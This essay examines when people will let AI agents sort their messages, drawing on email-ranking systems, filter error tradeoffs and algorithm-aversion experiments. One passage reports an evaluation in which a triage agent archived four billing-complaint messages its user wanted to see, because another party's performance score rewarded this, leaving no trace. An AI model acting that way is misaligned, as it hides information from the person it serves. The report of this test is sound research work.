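# When people will let personal AI agents decide what deserves their attention

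## What is handed over when an agent sorts your messages

An attention agent is an AI agent that reads one person's messages, calendar or news and judges what that person should see, in what order, and what can wait. Spam filters have done a narrow version of this job for decades. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can do a much broader one because they follow written instructions and work across mail, chat and calendar together. One current example is Duet, an app meant to decide "what needs you, what can wait", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026). Another is dots, the assistants that "learn what matters to you" in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta's Muse is a third, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treats it as the rival to dots.

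It is easy to see why people would want agents to sort their messages. Microsoft's 2025 report on usage of its office software found that the average worker received 117 emails a day, most of them skimmed in under a minute, and another 153 chat messages each weekday. It is still unclear when people will accept a machine's sorting in place of their own. Psychologists have studied that kind of choice since long before such agents existed, but mostly with forecasts, advice and alarms, so their results apply to inboxes only by analogy.

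### One morning's mail

Suppose a consultant wakes to forty new emails. A client wants to move Thursday's call to this afternoon. Her landlord has sent a lease renewal to sign by the end of the month. The other thirty-eight are newsletters, receipts, delivery notices and threads a colleague copied her on for information.

An agent that sorts this pile makes two kinds of judgment. It judges relevance when it decides whether an item matters to her at all. The messages from the client and the landlord do, and the furniture sale does not. It judges priority when it decides which relevant items come first, so the client's message goes on top and the lease can wait until the weekend. A mistake about priority delays a message, while a mistake about relevance can make her miss it entirely. A long enough delay is just as bad once the signing date has passed.

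The text of a message only partly determines whether it needs a reply. In *Measure Before You Train*, Lucca (2026) tested a working inbox agent called Foyer on 231 real emails in Italian and English, and had two outsiders label 60 of them without seeing the owner's labels. The outsiders agreed closely with the owner on what kind of message each one was (a request, an update, a newsletter and so on), scoring 0.81 and 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On whether a message needed a reply, the scores fell to 0.15 and 0.05. The owner thought 18 of the 60 needed one, while each outsider thought 5 did. The sample is small and comes from one inbox, and the owner saw a model's suggestions while labelling, but the gap is wide. Lucca attributes it to the owner's personal threshold for what deserves an answer, which a stranger cannot infer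 from the text.

### Ranking, summarising, hiding, acting

Delegating to a system means letting its judgment stand without making one's own, while taking its advice means considering its recommendation and then deciding. An attention agent can take over the consultant's mail to four degrees, which do not divide neatly into advice and delegation.

When an agent ranks a user's forty messages, it might put a client's email at the top and a furniture sale at the bottom, but all forty stay on the screen. The order is advice as long as she reads to the end, but if she stops after ten, she has let the agent judge the other thirty for her, even though the software works the same way in both cases.

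When the agent also summarises messages, it decides which sentences matter as well as which messages. She now reads "Landlord sent renewal papers" instead of the email. A summary that omits the signing date looks just as complete as one that includes it, so although she can open the original, she may see no reason to.

An agent that hides messages might archive thirty emails before its user wakes up. She can still search the archive, but only if she thinks to look. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes a test in which this went wrong. The evaluators set up a triage agent for a fictional product manager, Alex Chen, whose stated wishes included seeing anything from outside customers and anything financially significant. They then told the agent that its performance score would fall when Alex gave attention to billing complaints. In one run, the agent should have forwarded four messages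 on that topic or flagged them as urgent, but it archived all four. This was a single run, and the instruction was designed to tempt the agent. Still, the agent hid the messages because of a goal that someone other than Alex had set, and nothing in the inbox would have shown Alex that they were missing.

The fullest degree is acting, where the agent answers the client and moves the call. Other people see the result, and the consultant cannot unsend a reply. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 office tasks in an invented mailbox. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks, even though 99.7% of its software commands ran without an error. It passed 8 of 9 tasks that involved filing messages into folders, but only 2 of 12 that involved changing calendars. Stronger models have come out since, so the pass rate is probably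 out of date. The gap between the two percentages is the more durable finding, because it means the user can learn little from a log of successful commands about whether the agent did what she asked.

Real agents use different degrees for different messages. In six days of October 2026, Lucca's Foyer handled 129 emails, ignored 63 as noise, and created 14 tasks and 3 draft replies. A higher degree is not always more dangerous. For example, sending an automatic "thanks, received" does less harm than archiving a letter from a landlord.

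### The four outcomes of a filter

However an agent presents its work, each relevance judgment has one of four outcomes. The agent can flag an item that matters (a correct flag), flag one that doesn't (a false alarm), leave out one that matters (a miss), or leave out one that doesn't (a correct discard).

Recall and precision measure how well an agent sorts messages. Recall is the share of important messages that the agent flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are important.

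Suppose a person receives 120 messages a day, 6 of which need action, and uses an agent with 95% recall and 60% precision. For simplicity, only messages that need action count as important here, although plenty of others are worth reading. The agent catches 95% of the 6, or 5.7 messages a day. Those make up 60% of everything it flags, so it flags 5.7 ÷ 0.6 = 9.5 messages, of which 3.8 are false alarms. It discards the other 110.5, including 0.3 important messages a day, or about two a week.

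| Per day | Needs action | Needs no action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent flags it | 5.7 correct flags | 3.8 false alarms | 9.5 |
| Agent discards it | 0.3 misses | 110.2 correct discards | 110.5 |
| Total | 6 | 114 | 120 |

The 120 is close to Microsoft's count. The 6 is based on a study of Yahoo Mail, *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015), in which people who received about 100 emails a day replied to fewer than 5% of them. Replies are only a rough measure of how many emails need action. Some emails need a payment or a signature but no reply, and some of those users were probably neglecting messages that deserved an answer, since the share they replied to also fell when the researchers counted only mail from known contacts. In Lucca's sample, a far higher share of emails (68 of 231) needed a reply or a task, but Lucca chose the sample to cover every type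 of message, and it doesn't represent an ordinary day.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to grade this agent. It judges 115.9 of the 120 messages correctly, or 97%, but an agent that flagged nothing would score 95%.

Real systems can achieve the assumed recall. Of Lucca's 68 emails that needed action, the best generative model ignored 3, or 4%. A much simpler classifier, which learned from word frequencies in about two hundred labelled emails, ignored 12, or 18%. The tradeoff was that the generative model acted too often, and 19 of the 24 tasks it created were useless.

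An agent can usually miss fewer important messages by letting through more unimportant ones, or the reverse. It gives each message a score and hides those on the wrong side of a threshold, which the designer, or sometimes the user, can move. When Lucca moved the threshold for the simple classifier, assuming that a missed email is ten times as bad as a useless task, the number of missed emails fell from 12 to 7, but the number of unimportant emails left in the inbox rose from 4 to 33.

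Where the line belongs therefore depends on how much worse a missed message is than a false alarm. Lucca adds up an agent's errors, counting *c* points for each missed email, 1 for each useless task, half a point for each useless draft and 1 for each piece of noise left in view. Before any adjustment of the line, the simple classifier had the lower total when *c* was below 6.7 and the best generative model had the lower total above that, although with only 231 emails the differences could be due to chance. In the running example, suppose that catching the last 0.3 messages a day would take twenty more false alarms. The change is worth making only if one miss is worse for the user than about 67 false alarms (20 ÷ 0.3), which is surely true of a court deadline but not of a newsletter from a favourite author. *PRISM* (2026) applies this trade-off to an agent's choice to speak up or stay silent.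 The agent estimates how likely the user is to need help and to accept it, and it speaks only when the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold that depends on the likelihood of need and on how bad the two errors are relative to each other.

### False alarms show, misses do not

The user of the example agent sees every false alarm, about 106 over four weeks, and dismisses them. In the same four weeks the agent misses about eight messages, and she learns of each one late or never. The client rings at three to ask where she is. The landlord writes again. A conference organiser who gets no reply invites another speaker, and she never finds out that she was invited.

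Looking for the misses herself would be slow, because they make up only 0.3 of the 110.5 messages discarded each day, or about one in 370. If she read twenty discarded messages a day, she would find a miss about every eighteen days on average. She can judge the agent's precision from the flagged messages alone, but to judge its recall she would also have to read discarded messages, which she hoped to avoid.

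Researchers face the same difficulty. *Time and Space* (2026), a design for how personal agents store and use context, describes two ways a reminder can fail. It can go off for anything relevant and turn into a stream of notifications, or it can never go off because the agent lacks some piece of evidence. The evaluation measures unwanted interruptions directly, by their rejection, but measures missed reminders only indirectly, by how often the agent abstains. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person fails to notice or act on something because an automated aid did not point it out.

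People can also miss mistakes that are shown on the screen. Foyer displayed a type for every email, and on Lucca's sample that label was right 28% of the time, while calling every email an "update" would have been right 57% of the time. Lucca had built the sample around that label, so the 28% figure doesn't estimate its everyday accuracy. Still, nobody noticed the problem until someone counted, probably because a wrong label, unlike a false alarm, doesn't take up any of the user's time.

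### Too much trust and too little

Trust is the belief that a system will perform well, and reliance is acting on its output. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argue that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. People may trust a system but not use it because they have no time to switch it on, or because using it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds motives for relying on a system, such as saving time and reducing workload. The consultant may let an agent archive her mail on a day when she has a flight to catch, even if she doubts that it does the job well. Patton and Wickens reviewed studies of the link between trust and reliance in *The relationship of trust and dependence* (2024) and found that the average correlation across people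 was quite low. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that someone will delegate, and heavy use of an agent is weak evidence that its user trusts it.

Trust can be too high or too low only in relation to what the agent actually does. Lee and See use the term calibration for the match between trust and a system's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. For behaviour, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In the running example, a user who believes that the agent catches everything trusts it too much, and if she therefore stops checking, she unknowingly misses two important messages a week. A user who believes that it loses a third of her important mail trusts it too little, and if she checks all 110 discarded messages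 every evening, she gains almost nothing from it. Checking everything is not always a sign of distrust, though. A lawyer who knows that recall is 95% may still do it because one of the two missed messages could contain a filing date.

A single level of trust for the whole agent is also rather crude. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that differs between a system's functions, and the idea clearly applies to an inbox. When Foyer had already seen a sender, copying that sender's relationship to the owner (client, supplier, family and so on) from earlier mail was right 98.6% of the time. The best of three language models inferring the relationship from a single message was right 60% of the time. In Lucca's sample, 37% of the emails came from an address that appeared only once, and Lucca recommends that the agent ask the owner about a new sender rather than guess.

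## Two early systems that ranked email: Microsoft's Priorities and Gmail's Priority Inbox

Researchers at Microsoft and Google were ranking people's email long before large language models, and both groups published their methods. Microsoft staff began using Priorities in 1998. It estimated how much a user would lose by leaving each message unread and weighed that against the harm of interrupting them. Gmail's Priority Inbox, introduced in 2010, predicted which messages a user would act on, and Google measured how much reading time it saved. Neither group worked out when users are better off letting the system decide, but their papers contain most of the information needed to calculate this.

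### Priorities and the price of waiting

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) started from the fact that a notification disrupts the user even when the news is useful. When an email arrived, Priorities estimated how much harm it would do to leave the message until the user next opened her inbox, and how much it would do to interrupt her now.

To estimate the loss from delay, the program learned from sample messages that a person had sorted into classes, such as time-critical and ordinary. It used single words and cues that the researchers wrote by hand: whether the sender was one person or a mailing list, where that person stood in the company hierarchy, whether the user was the only recipient, mentions of future dates, and phrases such as "as soon as possible". For each new message, it calculated the probability of each class. Each class had a rate of loss per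 hour of delay, and the program averaged these rates, weighting each by the probability of its class.

It treated the user's attention in much the same way. A Bayesian network, which combines uncertain clues into probabilities, used her calendar, typing, open application and the sound in her office to estimate how likely she was to be, say, writing, in a meeting or chatting. Each state had its own cost of interruption.

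The system also had to estimate how soon she would check her mail without an alert. An alert only helps her see a message sooner, so it is rarely worth sending if she would see the message in two minutes anyway.

With two classes of message and two states of attention, the calculation is short:

*r* = *p* × *r*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *r*₂

*K* = *q* × *k*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *k*₂

Alert the user if *r* × *W* − *K* > 0

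Here *p* is the probability that the message is time-critical, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the hourly losses for time-critical and ordinary messages, and *r* is the expected loss per hour. *W* is the expected number of hours before she would look at the message without an alert. *q* is the probability that she is concentrating, *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the costs of an alert when she is concentrating and when she isn't, and *K* is the expected cost of interrupting her.

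Suppose the consultant is writing a report when the client asks to move Thursday's call to this afternoon. (The amounts are invented.) An hour's delay costs $30 for a time-critical message and $1 for an ordinary one, and the classifier gives this one an 80% chance of being time-critical, so *r* is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 1 = $24.20 an hour. She is equally likely to check her inbox in 30 minutes or in 90, so *W* is one hour. An alert costs her $10 if she is concentrating and $1 if she isn't, and there is a 70% chance that she is, so *K* is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = $7.30. The alert is worth 24.20 × 1 − 7.30 = $16.90, so the system interrupts her.

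The landlord's lease renewal has only a 5% chance of being time-critical. Its expected loss is $2.45 an hour, and an alert would leave her $4.85 worse off, so the system waits. If she later puts the report aside and the chance she is concentrating drops to 10%, *K* falls to $1.90. An alert about the lease would then be worth 55 cents if she won't check her inbox for another hour. Priorities could also combine several messages into one alert. Four like the landlord's would justify an alert costing up to $9.80, although Horvitz and colleagues note that adding the values overstates the benefit when the messages concern the same thing.

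They also acknowledge that a constant hourly loss is a simplification. If the client wants to talk at three, the message loses almost none of its value by two and nearly all of it by four.

It is also not obvious how to set the dollar amounts. The group asked people what they would pay to avoid a given interruption in a given situation, and Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption*, reported that users were comfortable answering. For that later work, people watched video of themselves in their offices and marked how costly an interruption would have been at each moment. A model trained on about five hours of one person's recordings then predicted that person's level (low, medium or high) correctly 73% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the most common level. For a second person the figures were 64% and 37%. When the researchers swapped the two models,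 accuracy fell to 28% and 32%, worse than always guessing the most common level. Two people are far too few to generalise from, but the result suggests that one person's tolerance for interruption is a poor guide to another's.

The evidence that Priorities judged messages well is encouraging but thin. One person scored 200 emails from three days by hand, from 1 to 100, and the scores had a correlation of 0.9 with the system's. That is a very close match, but it comes from only one person's mail, and that person had helped design the system. Horvitz and colleagues did not report whether users saved time or missed anything.

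Most users never had the full rule running, either. The version that circulated widely inside Microsoft sorted mail by its expected cost of delay and could play a sound, open a message or forward it to a phone. Only a separate experimental version weighed that cost against the user's attention. By 2003 the researchers had extended this comparison to instant messages, news and stock prices in a system called the Notification Platform, described in *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2003). The platform showed a net dollar value beside each item, and many were "in the red", meaning not worth the interruption. Microsoft's own history of the project calls Priorities the first system to rank email by urgency and an ancestor of Outlook's Focused Inbox.

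### Priority Inbox and what people open

Google, by contrast, wanted to rank mail for millions of people, few of whom would sort sample messages first. Aberdeen (2010) announced Priority Inbox in *Email overload?*, describing an inbox with three sections: "Important and unread", "Starred" and "Everything else". Users could mark a message as important or not with a button, but the system was meant to work before they did.

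Priority Inbox therefore learned from users' behaviour. In *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox*, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater counted a message as important if the user acted on it within a set number of days after delivery, for example by opening it, replying to it or marking it as important. If the user was active in Gmail during that time but did not act on the message, it counted as unimportant.

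To predict this, the system used several hundred features of each message. They included how much of the sender's mail the user normally read, whether the subject line contained terms she had recently responded to, and whether she had started the thread. It then added two scores together:

*s* = (score from the shared model) + (score from the user's own model)

The personal model could start with very little data because it learned only how one user differed from the shared model, which was trained on everyone's mail. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^−*s*), converted the sum of the two models' scores, *s*, into a probability. If the shared model gives a newsletter a score of −2, the predicted chance that a typical user will act on it is 12%. For someone who opens every issue, the personal model might add 3, which raises the total to 1 and the chance to 73%.

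The system marked a message as important when its probability passed a threshold set for each user. The engineers made the threshold personal because people disagreed about how bad the two kinds of error were and wanted very different amounts of mail marked as important. They could not infer this preference from behaviour, because many people open plenty of mail that they find interesting but wouldn't call important. So they let users adjust the threshold by correcting the system. When someone kept marking messages as important, or kept marking them as unimportant, the threshold shifted immediately. Corrections also counted for more than ordinary clicks in training the personal model.

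On about 160,000 messages that users had marked by hand, the shared model alone was wrong 45% of the time. Adding the personal models cut this to 38%, and adding the personal thresholds cut it to 31%. Each threshold is a single number, yet adding the thresholds removed as many errors as adding the personal models. People mostly marked messages that the system had got wrong, so the 31% is not an everyday error rate.

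Accuracy, measured against users' behaviour, was about 80%, plus or minus five points. Because of how the thresholds were tuned, the miss rate was three to four times the false-alarm rate. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that many of the "misses" were messages that people opened but would themselves have called unimportant, which would make the imbalance less worrying in a tool meant to catch important mail. That is plausible. However, they did not report what share of mail was important, so readers cannot calculate the system's precision or recall from these figures.

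Judging importance by behaviour has another weakness. People are more likely to open what they see first, so putting a message at the top helps to make the prediction come true. The engineers found that this raised measured accuracy by two or three points among active users of the feature. The same effect can hide mistakes. If the system puts an important email under "Everything else" and the user never scrolls down to it, the system counts the low ranking as correct and learns to rank similar emails low too.

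### How much time it saved

Google compared about 2,000 of its employees who used Priority Inbox with others who received similar amounts of mail. The Priority Inbox users spent 6% less time reading email overall and 13% less time reading unimportant email. Three months after the launch, *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that, among the public, typical users spent 15% less time reading email than Gmail users without the feature.

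Neither figure comes from a randomised experiment. People who turned the feature on may already have been more impatient with email or better at skipping it. The 6% figure is the safer estimate because Google at least compared people with similar volumes of mail. For someone who reads email for an hour a day, it amounts to 3.6 minutes.

Takacsi-Nagy also announced two changes in response to complaints from people who had chosen to use Priority Inbox. They wanted to know why a message was marked as important, so Gmail began to show a short reason, such as "Important mainly because of the people in the conversation." They also found Priority Inbox slow to learn, so Google made it respond faster to corrections.

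### When delegation pays

A user gains from letting a filter decide when the reading time it saves is worth more than its mistakes and the effort of watching for them. In symbols, delegation pays if

*S* > *m* × *c* + *f* × *d* + *v*

where *S* is the reading time saved per day, *m* the number of misses and *c* the average cost of each, *f* the number of false alarms and *d* the cost of each, and *v* the time spent checking what the filter rejected. It is easiest to count everything in minutes.

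This differs from the total Lucca used to compare inbox agents, which adds up errors but leaves out the time saved. Such a total can show which agent does best on errors, but not whether any of them is better than reading the mail oneself.

The consultant's agent from the earlier example receives 120 messages a day and discards 110.5 of them, with 0.3 misses and 3.8 false alarms. Suppose she would have spent ten seconds on each discarded message, or 18.4 minutes a day. Suppose also that each false alarm takes half a minute longer than the glance she would have given it anyway, and that she doesn't check the agent's decisions. Whether she should delegate then depends on how much time she loses to each miss. It might be ten minutes, for a late reply and an apology, or four hours, for a missed client call and repairing the damage.

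| Minutes per day | A miss costs 10 minutes | A miss costs 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time saved | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Cost of misses | −3.0 | −72.0 |
| Cost of false alarms | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Checking | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain or loss | +13.5 | −55.5 |

With the same 95% recall, the agent saves her over an hour and a half a week in one case, but in the other she loses more than six hours. She breaks even when she loses an average of 55 minutes per miss.

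That average can mislead, because a few misses may be far worse than the rest. The agent makes about a hundred misses in eleven months. If ninety-nine are trivial and one loses her a hundred hours of paid work, that one miss raises the average by an hour and puts her past the break-even point. She could have a very good year with the agent before finding this out.

Checking discarded messages at random is a poor way to catch misses. Only about one in 370 is a miss, so at ten seconds per message she would spend about an hour to find each miss. That is worthwhile only if a miss would lose her more than an hour, and in that case she should read all the discarded mail, so the agent would save her no time.

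Checking can be worthwhile if something indicates where the misses are likely to be. In Lucca's test, a classifier sometimes labeled an email as noise but also as needing a reply or a task. Showing the owner these contradictory cases, instead of hiding them, cut the misses from 12 to 9 and added five emails to look at. With the threshold adjusted to avoid misses, it cut them from 7 to 4 and added four emails. On a larger set of 722 emails that included many deliberately hard ones, however, the check flagged only one email, and the adjusted classifier still missed 13.

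### Both systems left the mail in view

The four-hour miss in the table assumes that the consultant sees the client's message too late or never. Priorities and Priority Inbox both kept messages where the user could find them. Priorities sorted them in a list, and if it didn't send an alert, the user could still see the message the next time they checked their mail. Gmail put the rest of the mail under "Everything else", further down the same page. When either system misjudged a message's importance, the user usually read it an hour or two late, so the loss from a miss, *c*, was small for most messages.

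The time saved was also small, because people still looked through much of the lower-ranked mail. If the consultant reads email for an hour a day and a ranked inbox saves her 6% of that time, she gains 3.6 minutes a day. With 0.3 misses a day, she comes out ahead only if each miss sets her back less than 12 minutes. A short delay to an ordinary message sets her back less than that. (This comparison is rough, since Priority Inbox had different error rates from the agent in the example.) A filter that hides mail can save her five times as much time, but each miss may do her much more harm.

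Users could turn the safer arrangement into the riskier one themselves. Aberdeen and colleagues report that people with Priority Inbox were more confident about archiving or deleting email in bulk, which they present as a benefit. This saves time, but someone who archives "Everything else" without reading it loses the protection of having it in view, and if most of the earlier sorting has gone well, she has little reason to notice the loss.

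Both designs have outlasted the methods behind them. *Argo* (Ray, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) lists Priority Inbox and Outlook's Focused Inbox among the sorting features of today's leading email services, and proposes labelling mail with language models instead. It estimates that using GPT-4.1 for this would cost $5–10 billion a month at current email volumes. The researchers cut that cost by a factor of about 150 with smaller models, but they measured quality by agreement with GPT-4.1, whose labels may not match what the recipient considers important.

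Google has meanwhile moved away from the ranked list. Its newer AI Inbox, announced in Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, gives the user a briefing instead. *More Gmail users can now use Gemini to skim through work emails* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the feature is now reaching workplace accounts in the United States. ACS's *Get ready for Gmail's AI Inbox* describes early footage that showed summaries and suggested tasks but no individual emails. The ordinary inbox was still there, one item further down the menu.

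## The forecasting experiments that named algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to use a statistical model after watching it make forecasts and seeing its mistakes, even when they had also seen it forecast better than they did. The experiments did not involve email, but someone with a ranked inbox has also usually seen the system make mistakes by the time she decides each morning how far down the list to read.

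The three researchers used the term "algorithm aversion" for choosing a human's judgment over an algorithm's despite knowing, or having seen, that the algorithm does better. They counted any formula or rule for forecasting from evidence, however simple, as an algorithm. Psychologists had compared such formulas with human experts since the 1950s, and the formulas usually made better forecasts. One review of 136 studies of health and behaviour found them 10% more accurate on average. Researchers also knew that people often preferred the human's forecast anyway, and they had many theories about why but very little experimental evidence.

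### Betting on yourself or on a model

In the first study, 361 people came to a university laboratory and played the part of a business school's admissions officer. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores, work experience and interview quality, and forecast how successful the applicant had been, as a percentile among classmates. Success was based on grades, the respect of fellow students and later jobs. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

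Beforehand, the researchers split people at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answer after each. Another saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers. A third made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the last group had no practice. Everyone then chose once whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned them $1. *An example data analysis*, which reanalyzes the original data, gives the number in each group who chose the model.

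| Seen before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | 59 of 91 (65%) |
| Own forecasts only | 57 of 90 (63%) |
| Model's forecasts only | 23 of 90 (26%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) |

People used the model less than half as often after watching it forecast, while seeing their own mistakes hardly affected their choices. Most people were happy to use the model before they had seen it forecast, so this doesn't show a general dislike of algorithms. Later experiments on advice found the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation.

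The model forecast better than the participants but still not very well. On the ten paid forecasts, it was off by 22 percentiles on average, compared with 27 for the participants. Betting on the model would have earned them $1.78 of a possible $10, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

The second study showed both forecasters to all 206 participants and varied the rules for paying them. People who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles chose the model less often than people paid under stricter rules. They were more confident in themselves (3.20 on a five-point scale, against 2.67), but the two groups were about equally confident in the model.

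Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, used a different task, in which people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers. After ten practice rounds, people chose whether they or the model would make one paid forecast, worth $1 if it was exactly right and 15 cents less for each rank of error. The larger study repeated the smaller one to rule out chance, because the researchers had seen weaker results in similar earlier work. The last study used the business school task again, but its 354 participants each chose between the model and a stranger from the first study, after seeing what that stranger had seen.

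### People who saw the model win

Across the five studies, 741 people saw both forecasters, and for 83% of them the model had the smaller average error in practice. If people simply chose the better forecaster, that 83% should have favoured the model.

In the first study, most people did not choose the model even after seeing it beat them. The published statistics imply that 61 people saw this happen and 19 of them (31%) chose the model, compared with 64% of people who had never seen it forecast. Of the 29 who did at least as well as the model, only 2 chose it. Relative performance therefore affected people's choices, but even those who saw the model win had less confidence in it than people who had never seen it forecast.

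The next table compares people who saw both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. It shows how many percentage points lower the share choosing the model was in the first group. Figures marked "about" are estimates based on the paper's test statistics and the assumption that roughly half of the people compared chose the model.

| Study | Human's extra error in practice | Drop, everyone who saw both | Drop, those who saw the model win |
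|---|---|---|---|
| Business school, self or model | 15% | 41 points | 33 points |
| Airlines, self or model | 97% | about 13 | about 10 |
| Airlines, larger repeat | 90% | about 15 | about 12 |
| Business school, stranger or model | 15% | about 24 | about 17 |

The ten-point drop in the smaller airline study could be due to chance, but the larger repeat makes it unlikely that chance explains all of it. The drop was much smaller where the model was roughly twice as accurate as the people. That may be because the model's lead was easier to see, although the airline studies also differed in their participants, task and pay. Users will probably judge an attention agent more harshly if it is only slightly better than they are at sorting their mail than if it is obviously better.

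People also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own. Dietvorst and colleagues are cautious about comparing separate studies, but suggest that aversion may be stronger when the algorithm would replace a person's own judgment. An attention agent usually replaces its user's judgment.

### Why errors count for more against a model

The researchers' main explanation is that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.0 to 3.2 out of 5 in the groups that had not seen it forecast and 2.5 to 2.6 in the groups that had. People's confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.5 and 2.7, whether or not they had just seen their own errors, which were larger than the model's. The drop in confidence in the model accounted for part of the change in people's choices. Most people who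 were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In the larger airline study, people who had seen neither forecaster expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only 6. They expected to get 17 right themselves, while participants actually got about 2. Someone who had seen only the model's forecasts therefore knew that it was much less accurate than she had expected, but had no such evidence about her own accuracy. Her decision to rely on her own forecasts is easier to defend than that of someone who had seen both sets of results and still chose the less accurate forecaster.

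A second explanation is that people think humans learn and algorithms don't. Participants rated themselves, or the stranger, as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model as better at weighing information consistently. In WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015), the psychologist Tania Lombrozo describes how people could therefore judge the same error differently, since a fixed rule's mistake suggests the rule is bad, whereas a person may do better next time. That is plausible, but the researchers collected these ratings only for exploration and did not test whether the belief influenced anyone's choice. It would have been a poor reason to bet on a person here, because nobody received feedback during the paid forecasts, so nobody could learn from them.

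### Preferring the riskier forecaster

Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti proposed a further explanation in 2020, after nine more studies. They argued that people feel the difference between a perfect forecast and a slightly wrong one much more strongly than an equal difference between two bad forecasts. This diminishing sensitivity to error, as they called it, leads people to favour whichever forecaster seems most likely to be almost exactly right, even if that forecaster does worse on average.

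Suppose someone's displeasure at a forecast equals the square root of its error. (Many other curves would give a similar result.) She can choose a steady forecaster, who is always off by 1, or an erratic one, who is exactly right half the time and off by 3 the other half.

| Forecaster | Average error | Average displeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 | √1 = 1 |
| Erratic | (0 + 3) / 2 = 1.5 | (√0 + √3) / 2 = 0.87 |

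She prefers the erratic forecaster even though its errors are 50% larger on average. She would stop preferring it only if its bad forecasts were off by 4 or more.

People who think of algorithms as steady and humans as erratic will choose the human for the same reason. Dietvorst told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". In the 2020 experiments, people were more likely to rely on themselves when the outcome was harder to predict, even though the algorithm always followed the best possible strategy. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future*, Dietvorst and Bharti concluded that better technology alone would not persuade people to use algorithms where outcomes are inherently uncertain.

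Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, later tested the idea with almost the same choice as in the example. In one study, 501 people made 20 practice guesses at the output of a "number machine", seeing a model's guess and the right answer each time. For some people the model was always off by one, and for the rest it was exactly right half the time and off by two the other half. Both versions had the same average error and the same expected pay. When people then chose whether to use the model or their own judgment for a paid guess, 36% of those who had seen the steady version chose the model, compared with 51% of those who had seen the erratic one. Being exactly right some of the time clearly made the model more appealing, but about half of the people who saw that version still turned it down, even though only 11 of the 501 had outperformed the model in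 practice.

People also care about large errors. In another of the studies, 92% preferred a model that was always off by one to a model that was perfect twice in ten tries and off by four or eight the rest of the time. The square-root rule also predicts this, since it gives an average displeasure of 1 for the steady model and 1.93 for the other.

Diminishing sensitivity does not fully explain the 2015 results. In the larger airline study, people thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, even after seeing it perform. Among those who expected the model to be exactly right more often than they would be, 63% of people who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. The gap is small, but a wish for perfect forecasts cannot account for it. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey, also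 found no sign that people mind each additional error less than the one before. However, it measured how many errors people would accept from an algorithm, not how far off a single forecast could be.

That difference matters for an inbox. A relevance judgment is either right or wrong, so its errors don't vary in size, and the survey is probably the closer comparison. Errors in priority do vary, because a message can arrive one hour late or five. A user with diminishing sensitivity to error might prefer an agent that shows half her important messages immediately and the other half three hours late over one that shows them all an hour late. Nobody in these studies faced that choice, and the first agent would be a bad one for someone whose clients expect an answer within two hours.

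### What carries over to an inbox

Judging by the experiments, a user will lose confidence in an attention agent after seeing it make mistakes, even if she makes more mistakes herself. The strength of the effect would depend on several things that differ between forecasting and email.

Participants saw the right answer after every practice forecast, whereas an inbox user sees an agent's false alarms but few of its misses. In the running example, 40% of the agent's flags are false alarms, so the agent seems much less accurate than it is overall (97%). Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms when they don't see the algorithms' errors. A ranked list exposes more of an agent's mistakes than an archive does, so if the forecasting result carries over, people may grow warier of the list, even though the archive is usually riskier.

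Participants also made a single all-or-nothing choice, whereas the consultant can let the agent handle newsletters but not client messages, and change her mind the next day. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a later paper by the same researchers, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. The 2015 studies therefore probably overstate how often people would refuse an agent outright.

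The model was a fixed formula that nobody could instruct or correct, unlike most attention agents. Dietvorst suggested to Chicago Booth that people might think a learning algorithm more capable of near-perfect forecasts, but he had not tested this. That belief could also work against an agent, since the airline participants started with high expectations of the model and so their confidence in it could drop a lot.

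Choosing the model didn't save participants any work, either. They made all the paid forecasts themselves whichever option they picked, and their choice only decided whether their forecasts or the model's counted. The main reason to use an attention agent is to save time, so a person with 120 messages to read has a reason to delegate that these participants lacked.

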